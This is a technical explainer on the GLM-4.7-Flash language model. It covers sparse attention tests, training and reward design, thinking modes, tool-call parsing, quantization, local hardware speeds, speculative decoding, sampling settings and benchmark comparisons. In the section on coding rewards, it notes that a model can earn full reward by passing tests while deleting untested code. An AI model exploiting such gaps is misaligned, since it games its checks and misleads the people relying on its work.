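MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. The GLM-5 Team used Flash to test DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces this work. A small component called an indexer quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the attention heads use only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek's version selects 2,048 tokens, so at 128,000 tokens the heads would skip more than 98% of the text.

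In the first of two training stages, the team trained the indexer for 1,000 steps and kept Flash's own parameters fixed. After this warm-up, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.21 to 71.35. At 32,000 tokens it fell by less than three points, to 90.09. The indexer evidently missed some tokens that the heads needed, and it missed more of them in longer texts.

In the second stage, the team trained the indexer and the model together on 150 billion tokens. This reduced the sparse version's shortfall against the original to 0.35 points at 128,000 tokens. At shorter lengths, the sparse version scored higher than the original, by 0.86 points at 16,000 tokens, 0.49 at 32,000 and 1.72 at 64,000.

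Those small gains may come from the sparse version's extra 150 billion tokens of training rather than the indexer. The original model didn't get that training, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse attention is better than full attention. A fairer comparison would have given both versions the same extra training.

The result looks stronger beside the team's tests of other ways to make attention more efficient. The team converted half the layers of the 9-billion-parameter model to each alternative and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. Limiting every second layer to a window of recent tokens lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens by 30.35 points. Choosing the layers more carefully reduced the loss to 5.69 points. Two methods that summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, as most layers of Qwen3.5 do, lowered the score by 11.28 and 8.25 points. The team converted a finished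 model, so these results are weak evidence about models that use such layers from the start of training. The tests also used a different model from Flash, so their losses can't be compared exactly with the 0.35-point loss.

In sparse attention, a token that the indexer doesn't select has no effect on the current step, even if it is still in memory. The GLM-5 Team calls the method "lossless by construction" because the model keeps every token and can select any of them later, but the drop after the warm-up shows that keeping every token doesn't prevent losses.

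Sparse attention still keeps every token, so it doesn't make the cache smaller. According to the report, it reduces computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The engine also reads less of the cache at each step, so it can keep less of it on the graphics processor. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a system, built for a later GLM model, that copies finished parts of the cache to main memory and frees their space on the graphics processor when memory there runs short. The downloadable version of Flash has no indexer, so its heads still read the whole cache for each new token.

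## How the model was trained to reason and use tools

Z.ai has published the dimensions of GLM-4.7-Flash's individual matrices, but very little about how it trained the model. The closest account is a 2025 report on the much larger GLM-4.5. How Flash reasons and calls tools is much better documented, because programmers need that information to build a harness.

### What Z.ai has disclosed

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, doesn't list the training data or the number of training tokens. It also doesn't mention distillation, which would mean training Flash on the output of a stronger model, most likely the large GLM-4.7. The GLM-5 Team used Flash for its sparse-attention experiment a few weeks later, but the training recipe in its report is for GLM-5. One of the first threads on the card's discussion page was about the base model, the version before training to follow instructions and use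 tools. With access to it, outsiders could measure how much the later training added.

The report that the card cites, the GLM-4.5 Team's *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes a model that shares several features with Flash. Both models balance their experts with router biases, which the team adjusted in steps of 0.001 over GLM-4.5's first 15 trillion training tokens and then froze. Both also use rotary position embeddings with a base of 1,000,000, which the team chose for long texts. But GLM-4.5 uses grouped-query attention and has a window of 131,072 tokens, so Flash isn't simply a smaller copy of it. Flash's longer window is closer to that of GLM-5, whose training included a stage with 200,000-token texts and fine-tuning on sequences of up to 202,752 tokens, which is also Flash's limit.

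Distillation from GLM-4.7 is plausible because Flash has the same thinking modes and tool-call format, and Z.ai used distillation in making GLM-4.5. But training both models on the same examples could have produced the same similarities, and Z.ai hasn't published enough to show whether it distilled Flash.

### The GLM-4.5 recipe

The GLM-4.5 Team trained its model on 23 trillion tokens. Training began with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The team sorted English and Chinese web pages by quality, discarded the worst and used the best pages more than three times. It sorted source code similarly, and also cut pieces out of the code and had the model fill them in from the text on both sides, as autocomplete in a code editor does. The second part of pre-training used a larger share of code, mathematics and science.

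Mid-training used smaller, more specialised datasets. In the first of three stages, the team joined files from the same project into texts of up to 32,000 tokens so the model could learn how one file depends on another. It also added bug reports with the code changes that fixed them. The second stage used questions with reasoning that another model had written. The third used texts of up to 128,000 tokens, including many synthetic records of agents at work.

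The team then made three specialist models, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. The report calls them experts, but they are complete models, unrelated to the experts inside a layer. The team trained each specialist first with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores.

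To combine the specialists, the team collected millions of their answers, filtered out the bad ones and trained the base model on the rest. Some of these examples included reasoning and others only an answer, so the finished model could answer with or without reasoning. Harder examples were more useful. When the team dropped the half of the prompts with the shortest answers, results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%. Using four answers for each of the remaining prompts added another 1% to 2%.

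A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions, call tools and avoid faults such as endless repetition. Many of these faults occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the team looked for prompts especially likely to trigger them.

Z.ai had changed its training method by GLM-5. It trained one model with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent work, then for general use. It then distilled from the earlier stages to restore skills the model had lost. Flash came out between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and Z.ai hasn't said which method it used for Flash.

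### How a coding task earns a reward

For coding, the GLM-4.5 Team took real bug reports and code changes from GitHub, along with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right result. The model works on each task in an isolated environment, and the tests determine whether it has succeeded. A malformed tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of zero. In its simplest form, the reward is:

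r = 1 if the tests pass and every tool call is well formed, otherwise 0

The model makes K attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each reward with the average:

advantageᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75, and the six failures have an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. It excludes text from the tools, so the model learns which commands to run, not how to predict their output.

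If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. In an experiment with a smaller model, the team switched partway through to problems that the model had failed all eight times but could solve at least once in 512 tries. Its score on a mathematics competition kept rising, while the score of a model that stayed with moderately difficult problems levelled off.

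A reward like this is only as accurate as the tests. If a model fixes the bug but deletes a function that no test covers, the attempt still earns a 1.

### The thinking modes and what they cost

Thinking is on by default in the GLM-4.7 series, according to Z.ai's documentation page *Thinking Mode*. A program can turn it off for one request and on again for the next, which Z.ai calls turn-level thinking. Z.ai suggests turning it off for quick factual questions and on for planning or debugging. A user on Flash's discussion page asked why the model couldn't make that choice itself. According to a later version of *Thinking Mode*, users can't turn thinking off in the newer GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.3-Flash.

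A copy of GLM-5's template, *chat template.jinja*, shows how a thinking switch can work. When thinking is on, the template ends the prompt with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, which the model continues. When thinking is off, the template ends the prompt with the marker that closes the block, so the model goes straight to its answer. Flash's switch has the same effect and probably works the same way.

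In interleaved thinking, the model also writes reasoning between tool calls, so it can interpret an error message before choosing the next command. This adds output tokens, which a home machine generates more slowly than it reads input tokens. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning before each of 30 calls adds 6,000 tokens, which takes two and a half minutes at 40 tokens per second.

GLM-5's template normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation while it works through a series of tool calls, then removes it once the user sends another message. With Preserved Thinking, the template keeps all of the reasoning.

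If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning for each of ten user messages, it outputs 30,000 tokens of reasoning with or without Preserved Thinking. With Preserved Thinking, the tenth request also contains the 27,000 tokens of reasoning for the first nine messages. Those tokens take up 13% of the context window and, at 54 KB per token, about 1.5 GB of KV cache.

Z.ai nevertheless says that Preserved Thinking saves tokens. One reason is that the model doesn't have to work out the same things again. The other is that the engine can reuse more cached results. It can reuse them only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one. When the template removes reasoning, the engine has to process everything after it again, including any long files the model read during the previous task. With Preserved Thinking, the old text stays the same and the engine can reuse all of it.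 On FlashX, reused input is also much cheaper. Z.ai gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often these savings make up for the lost space.

Preserved Thinking is on by default for GLM-4.7 models in Z.ai's Coding Plan service but off in its standard API. Z.ai made it the default everywhere starting with GLM-5.4. People running a model themselves have to set "clear_thinking" to false to turn it on, and only SGLang supported this when Z.ai wrote the model card for the large model, *GLM-4.7*.

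On Flash's card, Z.ai tells users to turn on Preserved Thinking for two agent tests, τ²-Bench and Terminal Bench 2. It doesn't explain why, but the template suggests a reason. In τ²-Bench, the model talks to a simulated customer while it looks up and changes records. Without Preserved Thinking, each customer message would remove the model's earlier reasoning, including its conclusions about the company's rules. In Terminal Bench 2, the model works through a command line, and the same loss would occur if the harness returned each command's output as a user message. Someone who uses Flash as an agent with the default settings may therefore get worse results than Z.ai did. GLM-4.7's card has the same instruction, and neither card gives a score without Preserved Thinking.

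### How the model calls a tool

The template puts a list of the available tools in the prompt, with each tool's name, purpose and parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a call between tags, which are labels in angle brackets. For example, to read a file, the model writes an opening tag followed by the tool's name, "read_file". It then writes the parameter's name, "path", in one pair of tags and its value, "cart.py", in another, and ends the call with a closing tag.

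Many other models write their tool calls in JSON, a common format for structured data. JSON uses quotation marks and backslashes as part of its own syntax, so a model has to put an extra backslash before each one in the code it sends. The line `print("done\n")` becomes `"print(\"done\\n\")"`, and a long file needs hundreds of these changes. The GLM-4.5 Team chose tags so that the model could write most code unchanged, and found that this didn't make the calls less accurate.

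The harness still needs JSON, so the inference engine includes a parser that converts the tags. vLLM's parser looks up each parameter's type in the tool's description. It keeps text exactly as the model wrote it and converts numbers and lists. A separate parser moves the reasoning into its own field so the harness can distinguish it from the answer.

### A bug fix from start to finish

In this made-up example, a shop's program should take 10% off a price of 200 but takes off 10 instead. The user asks the agent to fix the failing test. The harness has three tools, which run commands, read files and edit files.

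| Round | What the model writes | What the harness receives from the parser | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning that it needs to see the error, then a call to run the test | run_command, {"command": "pytest test_cart.py"} | "Expected 180, got 190" |
| 2 | Reasoning that the discount looks wrong, then a call to read the code | read_file, {"path": "cart.py"} | The file, including "return price - discount" |
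| 3 | Reasoning that the discount is a percentage, then an edit | edit_file, {"path": "cart.py", "old": "price - discount", "new": "price * (100 - discount) / 100"} | "1 replacement made" |
| 4 | Reasoning that the fix needs checking, then a call to run the test again | run_command, {"command": "pytest test_cart.py"} | "1 passed" |
| 5 | A short explanation for the user | Text without a tool call | Nothing, because the task is done |

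The model retains nothing from earlier requests, so after each tool call the harness sends the whole conversation again, including the model's reasoning and the tool's result. The template wraps the result in its own tags so the model can distinguish it from a user message.

### Where the loop can fail

The wrong parser can stop an agent at its first command. GLM-4.5 put a line break after the tool's name. According to vLLM's description of its newer parser, GLM-4.7 can leave out that line break and can also make calls without parameters. The older parser looks for the line break when it reads a finished response. If a call has no line break, vLLM passes it on as ordinary text, and the harness may treat it as the final answer. If the call contains several lines of code, the parser treats everything before the first line break as the tool's name, so the harness looks for a tool that doesn't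 exist.

It is easy to set the wrong tool parser. According to SGLang's *GLM-4.6* page, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 use the "glm45" tool parser, while GLM-4.7 and Flash need "glm47". But Z.ai's own command for Flash combines the "glm47" tool parser with a "glm45" reasoning parser. Anyone who mistakes this mismatch for a typo and changes the tool parser to "glm45" will break the tool calls.

A harness can also fail to return the model's earlier reasoning to it. Z.ai's sample program sends the reasoning back with each tool result, and a comment in the code marks this as the key step. SGLang's example for the large model, *GLM-4.7*, sends back only the call and the result. The agent still works, but the model's input in the next round doesn't include its reasoning for the call.

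Sometimes the model's reasoning appears in the visible answer. In the thread *Jinja模板是不是有问题* ("Is there a problem with the Jinja template?"), a user who ran the large GLM-4.7 in vLLM reported asking it to repeat a short sentence. The visible answer contained a five-step analysis of the request followed by the sentence, and the reasoning field was empty. This likely happened because the template put the opening reasoning marker in the prompt, so the parser didn't find it in the model's output. An agent with this fault could write its reasoning into a document meant to contain only the answer.

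The model can also write a malformed tool call. Some engines prevent this by allowing only tokens that keep the output valid. vLLM's version of this method forces JSON, so vLLM skips it for GLM models when a tool call is compulsory. If a call is malformed, the harness has to report the error and let the model try again. Unsloth's guide, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, advised against running Unsloth's files in Ollama, another program for local models, because of possible problems with the template.

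A well-formed call can still contain a bad edit. In a thread on *GLM-4.7-Flash*, the user g0t4 complained that Flash kept damaging `\n`, the code for a line break, in code unrelated to the request. It often deleted neighbouring characters or words too, even when told to leave the other code alone. g0t4 worked mostly in the programming language Lua, with an 8-bit version of the model in llama.cpp. The report dates from about half a year after the release, so January's routing fault is probably not the cause if the software was up to date. Nobody had replied three weeks later, so this is one person's experience.

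Mixed-up escaping could cause this damage, since `\n` needs an extra backslash in JSON but not between GLM's tags. But it wouldn't explain the deleted words. The user also didn't post the raw calls, which would show whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

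## Running the model on one's own machine

People who run GLM-4.7-Flash at home mostly use copies much smaller than the 62 GB original. A copy of about 18 GB fits on a 24 GB graphics card and seems to lose little accuracy. Users have reported speeds from 10 to 140 tokens per second early in a conversation, and every machine slows down as the conversation gets longer.

### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

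Quantization replaces each 16-bit parameter with a much shorter number. Each small block of parameters shares a scale, which the engine uses to convert the short numbers back to approximations of the original values. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which could, for example, represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7, leaving one of the 16 unused.

Take a block of four parameters whose largest is 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 7 gives a scale of 0.10:

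| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Divided by the scale | 7.0 | −3.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Rounded and stored | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the scale again | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Error | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

The model multiplies parameters by a token's numbers and adds the products, so some of the errors cancel. If the token's four numbers were all 1, the sum would be 0.50 instead of 0.45.

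One unusually large parameter makes the whole block less accurate. If the first parameter were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and the third and fourth parameters would both round to zero. Shorter blocks limit this error to fewer parameters but need more scales. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, 16 parameters share an 8-bit scale, so each parameter takes 4.5 bits on average. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 (Four-Over-Six)*, by tiyuvta, gives the same figure for a copy of a later Flash model. At that rate, GLM-4.7-Flash's 31.2 billion parameters take 17.6 GB. Unsloth's guide, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, advises having around 18 GB of memory for a 4-bit copy.

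Rounding harms some parts of the model more than others. marksverdhei's 8-bit copy, about 30 GB, keeps the router, the input table and the output matrix at 16 bits. In *GLM-4.7-Flash-MTP-4bit*, samithaj warns that rounding the router's parameters or its balancing biases stops it from choosing experts correctly. Myric stores attention, the shared experts and the token tables at between 6 and 7 bits per parameter. These parts total only about 1.8 GB, so nearly all the savings come from the routed experts.

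OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b with its experts in a 4-bit format, MXFP4. All 20.9 billion parameters would take about 11 GB in that format, but attention and the token tables are still at 16 bits, which adds two or three gigabytes. OpenAI also trained the model with the 4-bit rounding in place, so the 4-bit version is the original, whereas a 4-bit copy of Flash is a rounded version of a model that Z.ai published at 16 bits.

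### How much accuracy is lost

Myric compared three compressed copies with the 16-bit model on perplexity and on five programming tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The model worked on the programming tasks through a coding agent, and Myric then ran the 59 tests for those tasks separately rather than rely on the agent's account of its success.

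| Bits per parameter | File size | Perplexity | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5 GB | 12.1 | 55 of 59 |
| 4.25 | 16.6 GB | 12.7 | 53 of 59 |
| 3.40 | 13.3 GB | 13.8 | 53 of 59 |
| 2.62 | 10.2 GB | 15.8 | 38 of 59 |

Each copy had only one attempt at each task, so the 16-bit model's two-test lead could easily be luck. The drop at 2.62 bits is probably real. Most of it came from one task, writing a parser for mathematical expressions, where the smallest copy passed 7 of 20 tests and the others passed all 20. Unsloth recommends at least 4 bits. Myric's results suggest that slightly less may be enough for some coding work, but five tasks are too few to rely on.

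### What fits on a 24 GB graphics card

The card has to hold the parameters, the KV cache and some working memory. At 54 KB per token, the cache for a 32,000-token conversation takes 1.7 GB. Working memory varies with the engine and its settings, but 1.5 GB is a reasonable allowance:

18 GB + 1.7 GB + 1.5 GB = 21.2 GB

The remaining 2.8 GB has room for about 50,000 more tokens, so a conversation could reach roughly 80,000. The full window of 202,752 tokens would bring the total to just over 30 GB, which requires a 32 GB card. The full window would fit in 24 GB with Myric's 10.2 GB file, but that copy did badly at programming.

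Unsloth's guide also says 32 GB is enough for "full precision". That can't mean the 16-bit version, whose parameters alone need twice that much memory. A machine with 32 GB could hold at most an 8-bit copy, with almost no memory left over.

### Macs and other machines with shared memory

On a recent Mac, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory, so the model doesn't have to fit on a separate graphics card. A Mac with 32 GB can hold the 18 GB copy and a fairly long conversation, as long as other programs don't need too much memory.

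Memory speed largely determines generation speed here too. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 GB for each token, which limits a Mac with an M4 Max chip to 8 to 12 tokens per second. Flash reads only about 2 GB per token at the same precision, so memory speed alone would allow 160 to 240 tokens per second. Real speeds are much lower because attention and the many small steps in each layer also take time. *GLM-4.7-Flash-oQ5*, a page of user measurements for the Mac inference engine oMLX, lists 81 tokens per second for a 5-bit copy on the newer M5 Max.

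On a Mac, long prompts can take much more memory than the cache calculation suggests. In oMLX's *GLM-4.7-Flash-oQ6*, a 6-bit copy on an M5 Max used a peak of 23.6 GB with 1,000 tokens of context and 43.3 GB with 64,000. The compressed cache accounts for only about 3.5 GB of that increase. The rest is probably temporary memory for reading the prompt.

Some PCs share memory in the same way. On the forum of Framework, a computer maker, users compared results on AMD's Strix Halo chip in the thread *Super simple llama.cpp Vulkan GLM-4.7 Flash setup*. Two of them got about 38 tokens per second with an 8-bit copy, but one of them got only about 10 with the 16-bit model. Reading twice as much memory would only halve the speed, so the software was probably also handling 16-bit numbers badly. Another user needed nearly two weeks of updates and settings changes to get stable results. One of those changes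 was to a Linux setting, to let the graphics processor use most of the machine's 128 GB of memory.

### When the model doesn't fit on the card

If the model doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory, the engine can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. The routed experts are the best part to keep there, since they make up most of the model but only a few run for each token. Attention and the cache stay on the card because the model uses them in full for every token.

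*GLM-4.7-Flash IQ5_K Benchmark* measured this by running a copy of the model stored at about 5 bits per parameter in ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp. The machine had a 16-core AMD server processor and an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card with 96 GB of memory. The first prompt was about 31,000 tokens long.

| Where the model ran | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
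| Entirely on the graphics card | 3,723 | 99 |
| Experts in ordinary memory, the rest on the card | 1,635 | 67 |
| Entirely on the main processor | 100 | 20 |

The first request took five and a half minutes without the graphics card, nearly all of it spent processing the prompt. It took 30 seconds with the experts in system memory and the rest of the model on the card.

The benchmark suggests that a 24 GB card would also reach 60 tokens per second in the mixed setup, but a home computer would probably be slower. The test machine had 12 memory channels and most desktops have two, so reading the experts from memory could take up to six times as long.

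The mixed setup makes very small cards usable. In a thread under Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a user asks whether the model can run in 8 GB of VRAM and 48 GB of RAM. By Myric's sizes, it can. The parts outside the routed experts take about 1.8 GB and a 32,000-token cache takes another 1.7 GB, so both fit on the card, and the experts fit easily in the 48 GB of RAM.

If even the ordinary memory is too small, llama.cpp can read parameters from the disk as it needs them, but this is slower still.

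### Measured speeds

The measurements below are for a single user. They come from different people with different settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Hardware | Engine | Bits per parameter | Tokens in the context | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (data-centre processor) | SGLang | 16 | about 600 | 108 |
| Nvidia B200 | SGLang | 16 | about 4,200 | 72 |
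| Nvidia RTX 5090 | llama.cpp | 4 | almost none | 140 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | llama.cpp | 4 | 15,000 | about 50 |
| Two Nvidia RTX 3090s | vLLM | 8 | up to 8,192 | 19 |
| Apple M5 Max | oMLX | 6 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Apple M5 Max | oMLX | 6 | 32,000 | 35 |
| Apple M5 Max | oMLX | 6 | 64,000 | 17 |

The B200 results, from SGLang's own page *GLM-4.7-Flash*, show that an expensive processor does little for a single user. A B200 can read memory fast enough for about 1,000 tokens per second at 16 bits, but with one user it reached barely a tenth of that. It evidently spent most of its time on other things, such as starting a long series of small calculations. With up to 100 requests running at once, it generated 2,762 tokens per second in total.

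The two RTX 3090s were instead slow because they have no built-in support for the 8-bit format marksverdhei used, so vLLM has to convert the parameters as it runs. In a thread on Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, another user got 97 tokens per second from a single RTX 3090 with llama.cpp. The user didn't give the precision, but only a copy with 5 bits or so per parameter would have fit in the GPU's memory.

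Reading speed matters as much as writing speed for an agent that opens large files. The M5 Max read a 64,000-token prompt at 248 tokens per second, so the first new token would take more than four minutes to appear. An engine that keeps its cache between requests has to read that text only once per session.

### The missing attention kernel

At release, llama.cpp lacked a fast way to compute Flash's attention on Nvidia cards. A simple attention program writes every score to the graphics processor's memory, reads the scores back to turn them into weights, then reads the weights back to combine the values. Flash attention, whose name is unrelated to the model's, works through the earlier tokens in small groups. It keeps each group in the chip's own fast memory and updates a running result, so it gets the same answer, apart from rounding, without storing the whole table of scores.

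The code for this is a kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics processor and is written for particular vector sizes and numbers of heads. Multi-head latent attention is awkward to support because its vectors are so long. When llama.cpp's developers added it in 2025, in *llama : DeepSeek V2/V3 MLA implementation*, they switched flash attention off for the whole DeepSeek family with the note "embedding too large". A later kernel for Nvidia cards could handle the long vectors, but it processed heads in groups of 16. This suited DeepSeek's models, which have 16 or 128 heads, but not GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 20.

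People who switched flash attention on anyway got very low speeds, because llama.cpp then computed attention on the CPU. This probably happened to cmp-nct, who complained in a thread under Z.ai's model card that Flash was 20 times slower than gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090. Flash generated 40 tokens per second at the start and fewer than 10 after 15,000 tokens. When another user asked, cmp-nct confirmed that flash attention was forced on. With the setup corrected, Flash started at 140 tokens per second but still fell to about 50 after 15,000 tokens, compared with the 350 to 400 that cmp-nct reported for gpt-oss-20b.

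The repair let the kernel process heads in groups of four, which divides 20 evenly. According to Unsloth's guide, llama.cpp had merged the repair by 22 January, three days after the release. *tests : add GQA=20 FA test* (ggerganov, 2026) then added a test for 20 heads sharing one set of keys and values, to catch later changes that break the kernel.

### Why long conversations are still slow

The repair applied to CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its cards. The user engrtipusultan was using Vulkan, which works with graphics processors from several makers, and found Flash slower than three similar models. These are the speeds from the thread on *GLM-4.7-Flash*, with flash attention on:

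| Model | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second at the start | After 8,096 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 8 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 8 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 49% |

OpenAI's model started with an advantage because its parameters take up about half as many bits. This doesn't explain why Flash slowed down so much more than the other two 8-bit models. With flash attention off, Flash slowed down even more, losing 80% of its writing speed. But flash attention made reading slower on this machine. After 8,096 tokens, Flash read new text at 13 tokens per second with it and 39 without it.

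Both the engine and the model were to blame for the user's slowdown. Flash's attention needs about 2 million operations for each stored token, compared with about 0.8 million for Qwen3's. Once the context passes about 3,500 tokens, attention takes more arithmetic than all of Flash's active parameters, and a weak graphics processor soon slows down. A good engine on a strong card can prevent much of this slowdown. The RTX PRO 6000 still generated about 99 tokens per second with more than 31,000 tokens in the context, using ik_llama.cpp, which has its own code for this form of attention.

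For long coding sessions on modest hardware, gpt-oss-20b is therefore faster than GLM-4.7-Flash, and its lead grows as the conversation gets longer.

### Drafting a token ahead

The extra layer in Flash's download is used for multi-token prediction, which means it predicts one token further ahead than the main model. It combines the main model's final vector with the token the model has just generated, then passes the result through its own attention and experts. According to samithaj, the layer also has its own input table and output matrix. Together, these make up about half of its 1.28 billion parameters.

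The guess is useful because an engine can check several tokens in one pass. Suppose the model has just written "return" and the extra layer guesses "price" as the next token. The engine gives both tokens together to the main model, which computes probabilities for the token after "return" and also computes the token after "price". The engine uses the probabilities to decide whether to accept "price". If it does, the pass has produced two tokens. Otherwise the engine discards the guess and uses the main model's choice, so every pass produces at least one token.

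This is speculative decoding, and vLLM (2026) describes it as preserving the main model's output behaviour. The acceptance rule makes this possible. If the draft layer gave a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the engine accepts the guess with probability:

min(1, p/q)

If the draft layer proposes a token with probability 0.5 and the main model gives that token 0.4, the sampler accepts it four times out of five. After a rejection, the sampler chooses among the tokens that the draft layer rated lower than the main model did, with probability proportional to the difference. As a result, every token has exactly the probability that the main model assigned to it.

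Myric measured the gain on the smallest copy in llama.cpp, with two drafted tokens per pass. Writing speed rose 48%, from 78.7 to 116.2 tokens per second. In the coding tasks, the main model accepted about 65% of that copy's drafted tokens, which comes to 2.29 tokens per pass. Each pass took longer, so speed rose by less than the 129% that 2.29 tokens per pass would otherwise give. The draft layer has to run first, and three tokens together need up to 12 different experts in each layer, while one token needs four.

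The first drafted token is more often right than later ones, because the drafting layer has to build each later token on its own guesses, so errors accumulate. samithaj measured about 81% acceptance on chat prompts, and drafting took 6.7% as long as an ordinary step of the main model on an M3 Mac. The commands in Z.ai's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash-NVFP4*, set one drafted token for vLLM and four for SGLang.

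Most home users couldn't use the layer at first. llama.cpp added support in August 2026, when its maintainers merged jacekpoplawski's (2026) patch, *GLM-4.7-Flash MTP support*. Older versions of llama.cpp can't load Myric's files because they contain the extra layer. On Macs, the usual conversions leave it out, so samithaj published it as a separate download. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* lists built-in drafting on the Mac version only for Google's Gemma 4 models. That version also drafts only when the temperature is zero, a setting Z.ai doesn't recommend for Flash.

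### Choosing the next token

The engine's sampling settings determine how it picks each token from the model's probabilities. Unsloth asked Z.ai for its recommended values and published these:

| Setting | General use | Tool calls and coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Min-p (llama.cpp only) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Repeat penalty | off, or 1.0 | off, or 1.0 |

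A temperature of 1.0 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. A lower temperature suits tool calls because one unlikely token can break a command.

Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the chosen value and drops the rest, so 1.0 drops nothing. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the top token's. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.60, a min-p of 0.01 drops tokens below 0.006. llama.cpp's default min-p is stricter, so Unsloth tells users to set it themselves.

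A repeat penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have appeared recently, to keep a model from getting stuck in a loop. But code has to reuse the same variable names, brackets and indentation. Suppose the correct variable name, "price", has a score of 20 and a wrong one, "cost", has 19.5. If these were the only options, the model would choose "price" 62% of the time. llama.cpp divides a repeated token's score by the penalty, so even a mild penalty of 1.05 lowers "price" to 19.05. If "cost" hasn't appeared yet, it keeps its score, and the chance of choosing "price" falls to 39%.

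Early users could easily make this mistake. In a *GLM-4.7-Flash* thread asking for sampling values, one user planned to evaluate Flash with settings for Qwen3 models, including a repeat penalty of 1.05, until better guidance appeared. In a thread on Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash-GGUF*, a member of the Unsloth team said that turning off the penalty had solved the problems of more than 40 people they had seen or spoken to.

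That is probably too strong. Some of these people may also have downloaded new files after the routing fix, which would have improved their results anyway. In the same thread, a user running the 16-bit model with the penalty off asked for a Minesweeper game and still got random characters, then endless gibberish. Another user coded with 4-bit and 6-bit copies at the recommended settings, found Flash fairly reliable, and saw more looping from gpt-oss-20b.

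## Z.ai's benchmark results and the comparison with gpt-oss-20b

In Z.ai's table, GLM-4.7-Flash beats gpt-oss-20b on six of seven benchmarks, with the largest leads in agent work. Its lead in coding, the model's main purpose, is the most doubtful. Z.ai lists gpt-oss-20b at 34.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI reports 60.7% for the same model, slightly more than the 59.2% Z.ai reports for GLM-4.7-Flash.

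### Z.ai's table

These are the scores in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-4.7-Flash*, in percent. The last column is the difference between Flash and gpt-oss-20b in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | gpt-oss-20b | Flash's lead over gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 25 | 91.6 | 85.0 | 91.7 | −0.1 |
| GPQA | 75.2 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 3.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 3.0 |
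| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 25.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 79.5 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 42.8 | 2.29 | 28.3 | 14.5 |

In the first four tests, the model answers a self-contained question, and Flash and gpt-oss-20b score within four points of each other. The Qwen model beats Flash on one of these, LiveCodeBench. In the last three tests, the model works as an agent, and Flash scores far higher than both.

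Z.ai may have trained Flash more heavily for agent work, as it did with GLM-4.5. But agent scores also depend on the harness, which matters little when a model only has to answer a question. The table would show the same pattern if the other two models ran in harnesses that didn't suit them.

### What the tests ask

AIME 25 is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it.

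GPQA, which OpenAI labels "PhD Science Questions", consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Z.ai doesn't say which version it used, but its figure for gpt-oss-20b matches OpenAI's result on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of 198 questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many subjects. It includes only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong. Some are multiple choice, and others need a short exact answer, which another language model usually checks.

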